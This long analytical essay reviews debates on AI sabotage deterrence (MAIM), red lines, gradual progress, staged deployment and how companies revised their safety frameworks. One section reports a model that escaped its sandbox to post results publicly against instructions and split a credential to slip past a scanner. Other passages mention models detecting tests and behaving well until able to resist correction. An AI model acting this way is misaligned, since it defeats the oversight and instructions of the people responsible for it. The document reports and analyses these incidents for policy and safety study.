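Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, call this a "salami slicing problem". They compare MAIM with the nuclear standoff, in which each side watches for a missile launch. It can see the missiles coming, knows who fired them and won't mistake them for ordinary activity. AI development has no event like that. They ask what level China should treat as too much if the United States moves gradually towards AI far beyond human ability.

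A state that retaliates against a nuclear attack has to know who attacked it and have weapons that survived, but these requirements matter little for MAIM. Under MAIM, a state would act before the danger arrives, as Israel did against Iran's nuclear programme, and would already know whose data centre it wanted to disable. But the lack of a clear trigger is an even bigger problem for a state acting in advance, because no attack has yet shown it that the danger is real. Israel had less of this problem because it could measure Iran's uranium stockpile in kilograms.

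MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) makes the objection more precise. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of AI smarter than people. The essay, by David Abecassis, lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, and the first three are about the red line:

1. A state cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the line.
2. The other side can monitor the line.
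3. The other side can communicate the line clearly.

The other four concern whether the threat is believable, whether the sabotage would do enough damage, and whether the target state weighs harms against benefits at all.

Abecassis argues that progress towards self-improving AI will be smooth, with each new model helping researchers a little more, so it will be hard to justify saying at any moment that a state has crossed the line. A developer can also get closer to automated research without aiming at it, because a model trained to be better at programming will probably also be better at building AI. Better tools can improve the model further after training, in ways its developers can't fully predict.

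He also worries that the "breakout" distance, the gap between an acceptable use of AI and a decisive advantage, is short. Systems that write ordinary software one week could design their successors the next, with no new data centre or training run for a spy to notice.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney's later review of the debate, describes how the United States could use salami tactics against China. It could increase its computing power and the size of its training runs slowly, so that no sudden change prompted China to intervene. Delaney still gives a 60 per cent chance that China would use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months if it expected American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. He puts the chance that China will expect this at 70 per cent, and the chance that the United States will then back down at 60 per cent. Multiplied together,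 these give about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM works as its proponents describe. Delaney takes the salami-slicing objection seriously but does not think it decisive, though his estimates are one researcher's judgement.

### What a rival can observe

A well-chosen line is of little use if nobody can tell when a rival crosses it. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary by Jason Ross Arnold in AI Frontiers, argues that the United States and China can't observe each other's progress well enough for MAIM to work. They can track chips, data centres and computing power, but new algorithms and model designs are harder to observe and may matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which it had built for considerably less than leading American models cost, and senior American officials said it had surprised them.

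Arnold describes two mistakes the United States might make. It might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and attack. Or it might overlook a powerful new model design and respond too late.

Even a good warning system can give mostly false alarms if dangerous projects are rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 AI projects are dangerous, and a country's spies flag 18 of them but also flag 98 of the 980 harmless ones. Only 18 of the 116 alarms, or about 16 per cent, are real. A government that attacked after every alarm would usually hit a harmless project, while one that waited for certainty would miss some dangerous ones.

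Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, think this uncertainty could cause a war. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats their warning that neither side would know when "the critical moment of danger" had arrived. Each would study the other's projects with near-paranoid intensity, which could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Small steps could therefore defeat MAIM either because a rival never finds a step worth attacking or because it panics over a harmless one.

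Proponents of MAIM want states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, which would reduce this uncertainty. Abecassis finds the argument circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish a violation it would need inspections to detect. It could instead threaten to respond if its rival refused inspections, since a refusal is easy to see. But it would then be threatening projects that might be harmless, and other states would have good reason to resist what they saw as blackmail.

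### The reply from MAIM's defenders

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that MAIM already has a usable red line in intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research and development. They argue that sabotage would clearly be justified if a huge fleet of AI systems in a rival state were designing the next generation by themselves. They expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to respond. If this red line proved too close to the danger, inspections could help states enforce earlier ones.

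Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems willing to test the limit. Courts, similarly, enforce laws that use words like "reasonable" without defining them. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threshold as empty as "AGI" would not work, but they think a vague line would be a good enough start if governments kept talking about what they would and wouldn't tolerate.

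Finally, a state could respond to small steps with small acts of sabotage, then escalate to more damaging ones if its rival kept going. The early acts would show the rival that it had crossed a line, even if every other attempt to explain the line had failed.

Hendrycks and Khoja also judge MAIM by a lower standard than some of its critics do. A determined rival might carry on despite the threats, but it would have to spend money protecting its project, and it might choose a less dangerous method than recursion. If it refused to negotiate and fortified its data centres, others would learn something about its intentions. They add that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is a fair point about the source of the danger, but it doesn't help a government decide which warnings to believe.

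### Stopping at 99 per cent

If the line is drawn at "fully autonomous" research, a developer can automate almost all of its research without crossing it. Suppose a project takes people 100 days, and AI learns to do 90 days' worth of the work almost instantly. People still need 10 days for the rest, so the project takes about a tenth as long. In general, if AI does a share f of the work, research can go at most 1/(1 − f) times as fast as before.

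| Share of the work that AI does | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 2 times |
| 90 per cent | 10 times |
| 99 per cent | 100 times |
| 99.9 per cent | 1,000 times |

The real speed-ups would be smaller than these, because AI systems also take time to work and experiments have to wait for computing power. The formula also assumes that people take as long as before to do the work they still have.

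Still, Hendrycks and colleagues used a tenfold speed-up to show how dangerous a recursion could be. A developer might get some way towards that pace with people still doing a tenth of the work. It could then go from automating 90 per cent of the work to 99 per cent, and then to 99.9, without crossing the line as worded. Each step is smaller in percentage points but raises the possible speed tenfold. In theory, the developer could approach the line indefinitely, and the danger could arrive well before it got there. This fails the first of Abecassis's conditions.

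The people who remain could make research safer if their tenth of the work included choosing every experiment and deciding whether to stop a training run, rather than only writing up the results. But a team that approves a hundred times as much work as before can't check it with the same care. If an engineer approves everything the AI proposes, the research isn't "fully autonomous", but the engineer controls very little of it.

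Hendrycks and Khoja could reply that a government isn't bound by the wording of its own threat. China wouldn't have to spare an American project just because one engineer still pressed a button. On this reading, recursion covers a range of dangerous levels of automation, and a state could respond to a project that was well within that range. This would be useful against a sudden, large bid for automation, but less so near the edge of the range, where a laboratory increases automation by a few percentage points at a time.

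A more measurable line could miss the danger altogether. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, found that researchers disagreed about red lines for autonomous research. One said that the more concrete a line is, the more "decoupled" it is from the danger. A cap on computing power would have this problem.

The time available to respond is uncertain too. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a scenario in which AI takes 18 months to go from automating the engineering work of machine learning to surpassing human scientists in every field. The first half of that progress takes about 15 months and the second half about three. These figures are assumptions, but if they are roughly right, a rival that waited until the halfway point would have about three months to find out what was happening, choose a response and carry it out.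 For comparison, METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, even with the company's help.

The line would also become harder to enforce over time. Gan considers an agreed pause during which computing power keeps growing. At the start, a country six months behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the leader. After two years it would need less than six, because it would have more computing power. Halving the warning time roughly doubles the monitoring needed to deter cheating. In the main example, the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after about 19 months, even though nobody has cheated.

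### Can a vague threat stop small steps?

The power grid example suggests that a vague threat can deter, but it is an easier case than AI. An attack that blacks out a city is sudden, hostile and obvious to everybody, while training a slightly better model is routine. Rivals may also have left the grid alone for other reasons, so its survival doesn't prove that the threat worked.

Delaney offers a closer comparison in NATO's threat to shoot down Russian jets and drones. NATO countries don't say exactly what an aircraft would have to do before they shot it down, and Russia would probably be more aggressive if it knew they would never shoot. But this threat only limits Russian incursions, and a state that feared a rival's last few steps towards superintelligence would need to prevent them altogether.

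A vague line does have one advantage against salami tactics. If a developer knows that its rival will attack at the seventh of ten steps, it can safely take six. If it thinks the attack is equally likely at any of the ten, even the first step carries a 10 per cent risk. Halving the size of each step would halve the risk per step but double the number of steps, so the total risk would stay the same. A vague line helps in this way only if the rival responds to the total advance and not to each step by itself.

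The advantage shrinks if the rival silently tolerates one step after another. Suppose the developer thinks there is an even chance that the threat is a bluff, and that if it is real, the attack is equally likely to come at any of the ten steps. After nine steps without an attack, the developer should put the chance that the threat is real at only 9 per cent. But if it is real, the attack will come at the next step, so a developer with good reason to feel safe could set off a conflict that neither side wanted.

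Recent proposals disagree about how vague a threat should be. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, states that members may use force against a superintelligence project as a last resort, because its drafters think clear incentives deter better. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States keep a detailed policy secret and publish a "deliberately less specific" version. That policy, however, would use threats such as sanctions to deter theft and sabotage of American AI, including the attacks that MAIM depends on. A saboteur might therefore not know exactly which attacks would bring an American response.

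### Answering small steps with small attacks

A state with only one drastic response will often let a small step pass, as in the example with ten steps. Suppose it could instead use a small cyberattack that meant a loss of 1 for the state and worked half the time. Against a step that would mean a loss of 3, the attack would prevent a loss of 1.5 on average, so the state would do better to respond even if it expected no further steps. This is the best argument for an escalation ladder, and it fits Schwarz and Sonin's finding that threats work better when a state can carry them out in small pieces.

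But a small attack may also be less effective. In this example, it has to work more than a third of the time to be worth its cost of 1. Abecassis doubts that sabotage would succeed that often. Developers watch their training runs closely and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises that Abecassis describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects in secret, and both kept advancing, but more slowly.

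A delay can still be useful. If sabotage cuts a developer's pace by a fifth, the developer reaches a danger point in five years instead of four. The extra year might give researchers time to make the systems safer or governments time to reach an agreement. But a one-year delay is unlikely to make a developer give up if it wants a decisive advantage.

Graduated sabotage also closely resembles a salami tactic. The United States and China are enduring rivals, and each act of sabotage is a fait accompli that forces the victim to accept the damage or risk a larger conflict. The saboteur keeps each act small to avoid major retaliation and can expect to carry out more as it climbs the ladder. Its purpose may be different, since a state that only wants to stop a dangerous project would end its sabotage when its rival stopped the project. But a state losing the race could use the same attacks and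 justification to catch up.

Because sabotage resembles salami tactics, it gives the saboteur the same advantages, and the victim now has to decide whether a corrupted training run is worth a war. But the victim also has the usual reasons to resist early, because the first attack suggests that others will follow. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the American government declared that a sufficiently damaging cyberattack might bring a nuclear response. They suggest that the United States could also commit in advance to massive retaliation for any MAIM attack. Both sides would then be taking small steps without knowing which one would trigger retaliation.

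Secret sabotage is also a poor way to send a message. Hendrycks and Khoja say that deterrence doesn't require the victim to know who attacked it, since the risk of failure is enough to discourage a project. That may be true, but they also want early acts of sabotage to show a rival that it has crossed a line. A cooling failure that looks like an accident can't do this, because the victim has to know that the attack was deliberate and what provoked it. Even then, the victim may not respond as the saboteur hoped. After the explosion at Natanz in 2021, Iran enriched uranium to a higher level.

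### New ways to change the calculation

Under some proposals from 2026, countries would agree to make sabotage easier and less dangerous. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a scenario, meant as a recommendation rather than a forecast, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of the plan, each country could hold a kill switch for the computing power that the other added after the deal. The United States could also build new data centres in Mongolia, and China could build them in Canada, so that each country could destroy the other's without bloodshed if the deal broke down.

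In Maass's terms, a kill switch lowers the cost of responding and raises the chance of success. If it cost 1 to use and worked 95 per cent of the time, it would save 2.85 on average against a step of 3, so even a single small step could justify using it. The plan would address the weakness that salami tactics exploit. But it would cover only the machines that each side declared, and both governments would first have to agree to let a rival switch off their data centres, which already requires a great deal of restraint.

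Other researchers want to make sabotage harder. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry resilient enough to survive disruption, and Mazarr's alternative to MAIM also relies on resilience. If this approach worked, small acts of sabotage would achieve less, and a rival that still wanted to stop the project would have to consider larger attacks.

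*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that the United States could make a preventive war less likely by convincing its adversaries that it wouldn't use a decisive advantage to dominate them. They would then expect to lose less from further American steps. But a state using salami tactics would make the same promise, so to be believed, the United States would have to give up something that an aggressor wouldn't. Reassurance also wouldn't reduce the risk of losing control of an AI system, because good intentions don't make the system safer.

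### Adding a shared catastrophe

The following example adds loss of control to Maass's model, with invented numbers. Let p be the chance that a step causes a catastrophe, and L the cost of that catastrophe to each side. Assume that reversing the step also removes the danger. With no later steps expected, the rival should act when

r < v(i + pL).

Suppose, as before, that retaliation costs 10 and works half the time, and that the step costs the rival 3. If a catastrophe would cost each side 1,000, the condition becomes

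10 < 0.5(3 + 1,000p),

so the rival should act only if it thinks the chance of catastrophe is above 1.7 per cent.

The state taking the step has a reason to stop at a much lower risk of catastrophe. If the step brings it a benefit of 3 and a loss of 1, its net gain is 2 when nothing goes wrong. It should stop once the expected loss from catastrophe, 1,000p, is more than 2, which happens when p, the chance of catastrophe, is above 0.2 per cent. Between 0.2 and 1.7 per cent, the developer has a reason to stop although its rival has no reason to attack.

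The gap grows if attacking is more dangerous, as it would be between two nuclear powers. If the rival's loss from retaliation were 100, it should attack only when the risk is above 19.7 per cent, while the developer's own limit would stay at 0.2 per cent. On these numbers, a developer's fear for itself would restrain it long before the threat of sabotage did.

This restraint depends on the developer recognising the risk, and NASA's managers badly underestimated the risk of a shuttle accident before Challenger. If a developer thinks a step carries a 0.1 per cent risk and its rival thinks the risk is 3 per cent, the developer will go ahead and the rival will have a reason to sabotage the project. The sabotage could prevent a catastrophe whose risk the developer had underestimated, or destroy a safe project because the rival had overestimated the danger.

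The developer must also believe that stopping would make a difference. Suppose the step would have the same outcome, safe or disastrous, whoever takes it, and the developer is 90 per cent sure that its rival will take it soon. Stopping then removes only a tenth of the risk, so the developer's limit rises from 0.2 to 2 per cent. If the developer is certain that the rival will take the step, it has no reason to stop alone, however high the risk.

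*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses this problem to explain why fear may restrain states less in an AI race than in a nuclear standoff. When both sides can retaliate, a state that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so the more destructive a war would be, the more reason it has to wait. Waiting isn't safe in the paper's AI race, because the leader will either keep control of its AI and dominate the state that waited, or lose control, in which case both suffer.

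Shared danger can still lead both sides to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms whose AI capabilities may outpace progress in safety. Once that happens, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Suppose their profits grow by 4 per cent a year if both race, and by 2 per cent if both keep pace with safety. If racing carried a constant risk of disaster above 2 per cent a year, both would be better off keeping pace. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a game between two states to work out how harmful superintelligence would have to be for pausing to be in a state's own interest.

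But the firms don't always reach the outcome that is better for both. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the stable outcome when the risk is low, and that it stops being stable when the risk is high enough. In between, both racing and restraint can be stable, because each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, since a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its competitor responds. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. If so, secrecy inside AI laboratories makes sabotage harder to target and also makes the fear of a shared catastrophe less effective as a restraint.

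## Could gradual progress make conflict and disaster less likely?

Gradual progress makes a rival's AI project hard to stop, but it may also reduce the need to stop it. Some people think it lowers the risk of war, because no state suddenly gains an advantage that its rivals would fight to prevent. Others think it lowers the risk of losing control of an AI system, because developers can find faults while the consequences are still small. These claims are independent and rest on very different evidence.

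### No single moment to fight over

Mazarr bases his alternative to MAIM on gradual progress. He expects superintelligence to come through "a thousand incremental steps", and at different times in different fields. He thinks biology and strategic decision-making are so complicated that a more intelligent system would not bring proportionate gains. Even a discovery would need testing and manufacturing before it gave a country any advantage. No single moment would therefore let one state dominate the others, so rivals would not face a deadline for attacking.

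Mazarr concedes that what governments believe matters at least as much as what is true. So far their beliefs seem to support his argument. American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay there, while most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. He accepts that this could change if a single decisive threshold appeared.

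His strategy, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, has four parts:

1. **Restraint and reassurance.** The United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and they cooperate against shared dangers such as biological weapons designed with AI.
2. **Intelligence and awareness.** The United States learns as much as it can about foreign AI programmes and watches for accidents and misuse.
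3. **Continued investment.** It keeps developing and applying AI so that it never falls decisively behind.
4. **Resilience.** It disperses and protects its data centres, and prepares the rest of society for attacks and accidents involving AI.

Mazarr considers resilience the most important. He argues that peace in the Cold War depended on each side's ability to survive a first strike and retaliate, whereas MAIM depends on a constant threat to strike first. If a state's AI industry could survive an attack, the state would have less to fear and its rival would have less to gain from attacking.

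The promises are harder to rely on. *Demonstrating Restraint* points out that a state's behaviour today may reveal little about how it would act with a far larger lead. Its leaders may also change, or want more as they become able to get more. Gradual progress should help a little, because rivals can watch how a state uses each modest advantage, but a state that wanted to dominate could behave well until its lead was large enough. Still, *Demonstrating Restraint* notes that a promise doesn't have to be fully convincing. A rival that already doubts whether a decisive advantage is possible may need only a little reassurance to decide against war.

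### Does power change gradually too?

Fearon's model of territorial bargaining gives Mazarr's argument firmer support. In the model, gradual shifts in power lead to small concessions, while sudden jumps can cause war. If AI shifted power smoothly, states would probably make such concessions, perhaps over trade or disputed waters. But steady gains in AI capabilities could still cause a sudden jump in power, for example by making a rival's submarines easier to find.

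Fearon thinks such a jump is unlikely. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that even superintelligence would struggle to disarm a country with well-protected nuclear forces. An attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at about the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole attack. For example, an attack that needed 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9 per cent reliable, would succeed only 37 per cent of the time.

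The defender could also respond by building decoys, hiding submarines in large lakes or smuggling bombs into the attacker's country. Meanwhile, the attacker would need time to turn its new ideas into factories, weapons and trained forces. Fearon concludes that reaching advanced AI first is unlikely to bring a "discontinuous leap" in military advantage over a nuclear-armed state.

This is the best reason to expect power to change more slowly than capability, although it concerns weapons that nobody has built. Fearon acknowledges that cyberattacks on an opponent's communications might give a large short-term advantage in conventional war. Efforts to restore nuclear deterrence could also start a dangerous arms race.

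Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis. Like Mazarr, however, they have doubts about preventive war, and they find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. They think an attack would be much more likely if a rival's AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves, which gradual progress would avoid.

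### Bargaining over the pace

A state can grow stronger by developing better AI without any concession from its rival, so keeping the peace may depend on a bargain over the pace of progress. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) examined when states can make such a bargain.

Suppose two states divide a territory over two years. Holding all of it is worth 1 a year, and next year counts for 0.9 as much as this year. A war lowers each state's payoff by 0.2 and gives the winner the whole territory from then on. The rising state has a 30 per cent chance of winning a war this year and a 70 per cent chance next year.

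If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 1.9 − 0.2, or 1.13. The rising state's most generous offer is the entire territory for this year, which is worth 1. But next year the rising state will be strong enough to leave the declining state with only what it could get by fighting then, which is 0.3 − 0.2, or 0.1. That is worth 0.09 today, so the offer is worth 1.09 in total, and the declining state fights. If the rising state's chance of winning rose to only 60 per cent next year, the same offer would be worth 1.18 and the declining state would accept it.

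A promise to be generous next year wouldn't help, because nobody could enforce it. But the rising state could give up some of its future strength now, for example by scrapping weapons or cancelling a programme. Chadefaux proves that if the two states can bargain over power itself in this way, they never fight, however large the expected shift.

States have made such bargains. After the First World War, the United States planned a navy "second to none" and could afford to build one stronger than Britain's. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, it scrapped 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. Chadefaux suspects many other bargains leave no trace, because states hold back before a quarrel begins. In the eighteenth century, for instance, the French minister Choiseul deliberately kept France's navy at two-thirds the size of Britain's.

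AI is harder to bargain over than battleships because a country that slows its AI development may give up economic growth as well as military power. Chadefaux shows that bargaining can fail when the same thing provides both power and prosperity, especially if the rising state cares less about the future than the declining one does. Bargaining can also fail when capabilities come in large, indivisible pieces, as with a first nuclear weapon, or when more than two states are involved.

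States also can't hand back knowledge. Chadefaux thinks this matters less than it seems, because knowledge needs material resources to produce power. For AI, those resources include chips and data centres. A treaty could limit them, although more efficient methods could make such a limit less effective. Without such an agreement, even a slow shift in power can lead to war if it persists, as Krainin found.

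### The cost of a long, quiet transition

A state that keeps conceding may avoid war and still lose everything, as the weaker state does in Fearon's example. Nuclear weapons might stop the concessions before that point. Fearon's chapter gives the example of North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but is quite secure against invasion because it has nuclear weapons. This resembles defence dominance in his earlier model, where a state can lose a good deal and still defend what remains. If AI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, a nuclear power that falls behind might lose influence and markets but would probably survive as an independent state. A country with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally would be much less secure.

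Sarah Kreps raises a different objection in the same collection. She thinks the most dangerous time is the long, ambiguous period before artificial general intelligence (AGI), when governments can only guess at each other's capabilities and intentions. The longer this period lasts, the more chances they have to miscalculate, so faster progress might be safer if rivals could observe it.

Suppose each ambiguous year carries a 2 per cent risk of war. The total risk is about 10 per cent over five years and about 26 per cent over 15. A transition that takes three times as long therefore has to cut the yearly risk to about a third to keep the total the same. Gradual progress might do that by removing the sudden advantages that states fear most. But Kreps's alternative requires governments to see each other's progress, and a fast race gives them strong reasons to hide it.

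### What developers learn by releasing in stages

AI developers also argue for small steps, an approach they call iterative deployment. They release systems in stages so that people have time to adapt and faults come to light before systems become more powerful. In 2019, OpenAI feared misuse of its language model GPT-2, so it released a small version in February and the full model in November.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a statement from 2025, treats the steady growth in AI's usefulness as an advantage for safety. The company said it couldn't predict every problem from theory and had to learn from real-world use. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its own history. He argued that the statement favoured releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.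 The engineers who wanted to delay Challenger's launch faced a similar burden of proof.

A month later, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively, then withdrew it within days, as iterative deployment is supposed to allow. OpenAI's tests before release had not measured flattery, so public use revealed something new. But Brundage cites the case in the RAND collection as a sign that competition was making companies cut corners. Developers had sometimes held models back for many months, but by 2025 outside testers often had only days or weeks. More careful testing might therefore have revealed part of what the public discovered.

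OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) provides stronger evidence for releasing in stages. It describes the limited internal use of a model that could work on a problem for very long periods and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Earlier models usually stopped when they met security barriers, but this one kept trying to get past them.

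OpenAI staff told the model to post the results of one task only on Slack, the company's messaging service, but the task's instructions asked for results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it, and posted the results on GitHub. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using an access credential. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and joined them only when the program ran, so the scanner never checked the whole credential.

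OpenAI noticed that each action could look acceptable even though nobody would have approved the whole sequence. The model had, in effect, got past a safeguard by splitting a forbidden act into smaller steps. OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions. When staff replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught much more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access.

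Existing tests had missed these faults, and limited use exposed them while the harm was small. OpenAI was assessing its own work, so an outside evaluator might have been less satisfied, but the company still learned something from this stage and acted on it.

### Lessons that come too late

Staged release can prevent a disaster only if a dangerous fault first appears in a milder form, the developer notices it, and the developer fixes it properly. If each step had an 80 per cent chance of happening, given the ones before it, staged release would work only about half the time.

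A mild form of the problem may never appear. As Rendall and colleagues point out, frontier AI systems can often tell when someone is testing them, and they sometimes adjust their behaviour. A system with harmful goals might also behave well until it was powerful enough to resist correction. Its earlier good behaviour would then be weak evidence of what it would do later.

A lesson from one system may not protect another in time. In July 2026, the same month OpenAI published its account, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

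Some consequences also continue after a pause. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub post, but other people had already seen the model's new training method, and six later record-breaking entries in the same competition cited it. The leak was harmless because the method only trained small language models faster. If the model had copied itself or published instructions for a weapon, closing the page would have achieved much less.

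Releasing systems in stages also helps the public less when the early stages happen inside a company. OpenAI announced the model's mathematical result in May but described its misbehaviour only in July. The company could learn from using the model internally, but people outside couldn't adapt to risks they didn't know about. If the main danger comes from AI systems doing AI research, a company could reach the danger point during this internal stage, while its public products were improving only modestly.

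### When a lower risk of war raises the other risk

Rendall and colleagues suggest that policymakers who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to start a preventive war over it, but more likely to underestimate the risk of losing control. Gradual progress could have the same mixed effect, because steps that don't alarm a rival may not alarm a regulator either. Rendall and colleagues also fear that apparent success in controlling AI could make governments and companies careless, much as decades without a nuclear war have led states to behave as though deterrence will never fail.

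The evidence differs too. The case that gradual progress prevents war rests on formal models and on history, mostly involving land, ships and nuclear weapons. Nobody has seen how a nuclear power would react to a rival on the verge of superintelligence. For loss of control, researchers can observe real AI systems breaking rules and see whether the fixes work. But these systems have been too weak to cause a catastrophe, so success with them is limited evidence about much stronger ones.

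Bargaining can also keep the peace without making AI any safer. The risk of war depends largely on relative power, and if the United States and China both doubled their pace, neither would gain on the other. But developers in both countries would have half as long to find and fix faults between one level of capability and the next, so even a peaceful race could end in disaster for both.

Root (2026) finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that adding cumulative shared dangers to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. A deal that slowed both countries equally would preserve the balance of power and give researchers more time. The deal would make loss of control less likely only if developers used that time to make their systems safer and neither country kept advancing in secret.

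## Have developers and governments held their lines as models came near them?

Most leading AI developers set limits for themselves before their models reached those limits. They set them in frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies that specify which capabilities require which safeguards, or a halt. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 12 companies with such a policy.

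The companies have often rewritten these policies. Anthropic alone published eight versions in less than three years. A company might weaken a limit because its competitors would otherwise overtake it, because it has learned that the danger lies elsewhere, or because nobody can tell whether a model has crossed the line.

These explanations should leave different traces. If companies were responding to new evidence, they would presumably publish it and tighten some limits as well as loosen others. If they were responding to competition, they should weaken whichever requirements take the most time or money. If the problem were measurement, they should express doubt about whether a model had crossed the line before changing their policies. But that doubt needn't lead them to weaken anything, since they can act as if the model had crossed it.

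### Biological weapons

Anthropic mostly kept its promises on biological weapons. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The company would apply ASL-3 if a model could help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. ASL-3 safeguards included filters on what users ask and what the model answers, and better protection against theft of the model. Anthropic activated them in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, although it had not established that the model could provide this kind of help.

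Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" when explaining a later rewrite of the policy. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it couldn't argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing those tests doesn't prove that a model can help somebody make a weapon, so Anthropic couldn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a large laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Stronger models also exist by the time such trials finish. If a trial takes six months and a new model sets a record every seven or eight weeks, three or four record-setting models will appear while it runs.

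It was very hard to tell whether a model had crossed the threshold, and Anthropic treated its doubt as a reason to act. It could do so because the filters came at what it called a reasonable cost. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent that July.

Anthropic did weaken one part of its promise on 14 May 2025, about a week before the activation, when it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard already excluded theft by highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and the change extended that exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. In the policy's change log, Anthropic (2026) called this a minor revision and cited no new evidence about insiders. The timing suggests that the company reduced the requirement to what it could deliver by the release date, although it may have decided that nobody could meet the original one.

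In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had overlooked for eleven months, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anyone who had read only the policy would have thought the line was holding throughout that time. Anthropic then raised its estimate of the risk from already known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low".

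### Automated research

The limit on automated AI research changed much more, as successive versions of Anthropic's policy show:

| Version | Threshold | What crossing it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 (March 2025), lower threshold | A model can do all the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic | A written case that the company has reduced the risks from misaligned models to an acceptable level |
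| 2.1 (March 2025), upper threshold | A model can dramatically speed up AI progress | Stricter standards, which Anthropic never fully defined |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | A model can compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Work towards the relevant goals in the company's own safety roadmap |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | The same, but counting progress in AI capabilities and not researchers' productivity | The same |

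On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold. It added that a crossing was becoming hard to rule out, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it liked. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every clearly stronger model, whether or not the model crossed the threshold, and it published one for Opus 4.6 that day. Two weeks later it abolished the lower threshold, leaving one that was roughly the same as the old upper threshold.

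Anthropic had stated its doubts about measurement before it changed the threshold, so the measurement problem was real. But when the company faced the same problem in biology, it acted as though the model had crossed the threshold. The sabotage report was a step toward doing the same here, but Anthropic then raised the threshold. New evidence doesn't explain that change well, because nobody had shown that a model able to replace a junior researcher was harmless.

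Williams and Freund report that Anthropic gave another reason, which is that a company has an incentive not to admit it has crossed a threshold if crossing brings very costly safeguards or even a pause. This is a serious weakness in any red line that a company enforces on itself. Anthropic dealt with it by reducing the consequences of crossing. It could instead have kept the original limit and let somebody else decide whether a model had crossed it.

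The April clarification mattered because, if the threshold had counted researchers' productivity, then on Thomas Kwa's disputed estimate the company might have crossed it within weeks. Progress in capabilities is a better guide to the danger, since productive researchers can still lack ideas or computing power. But capabilities progress is harder to measure from outside the company.

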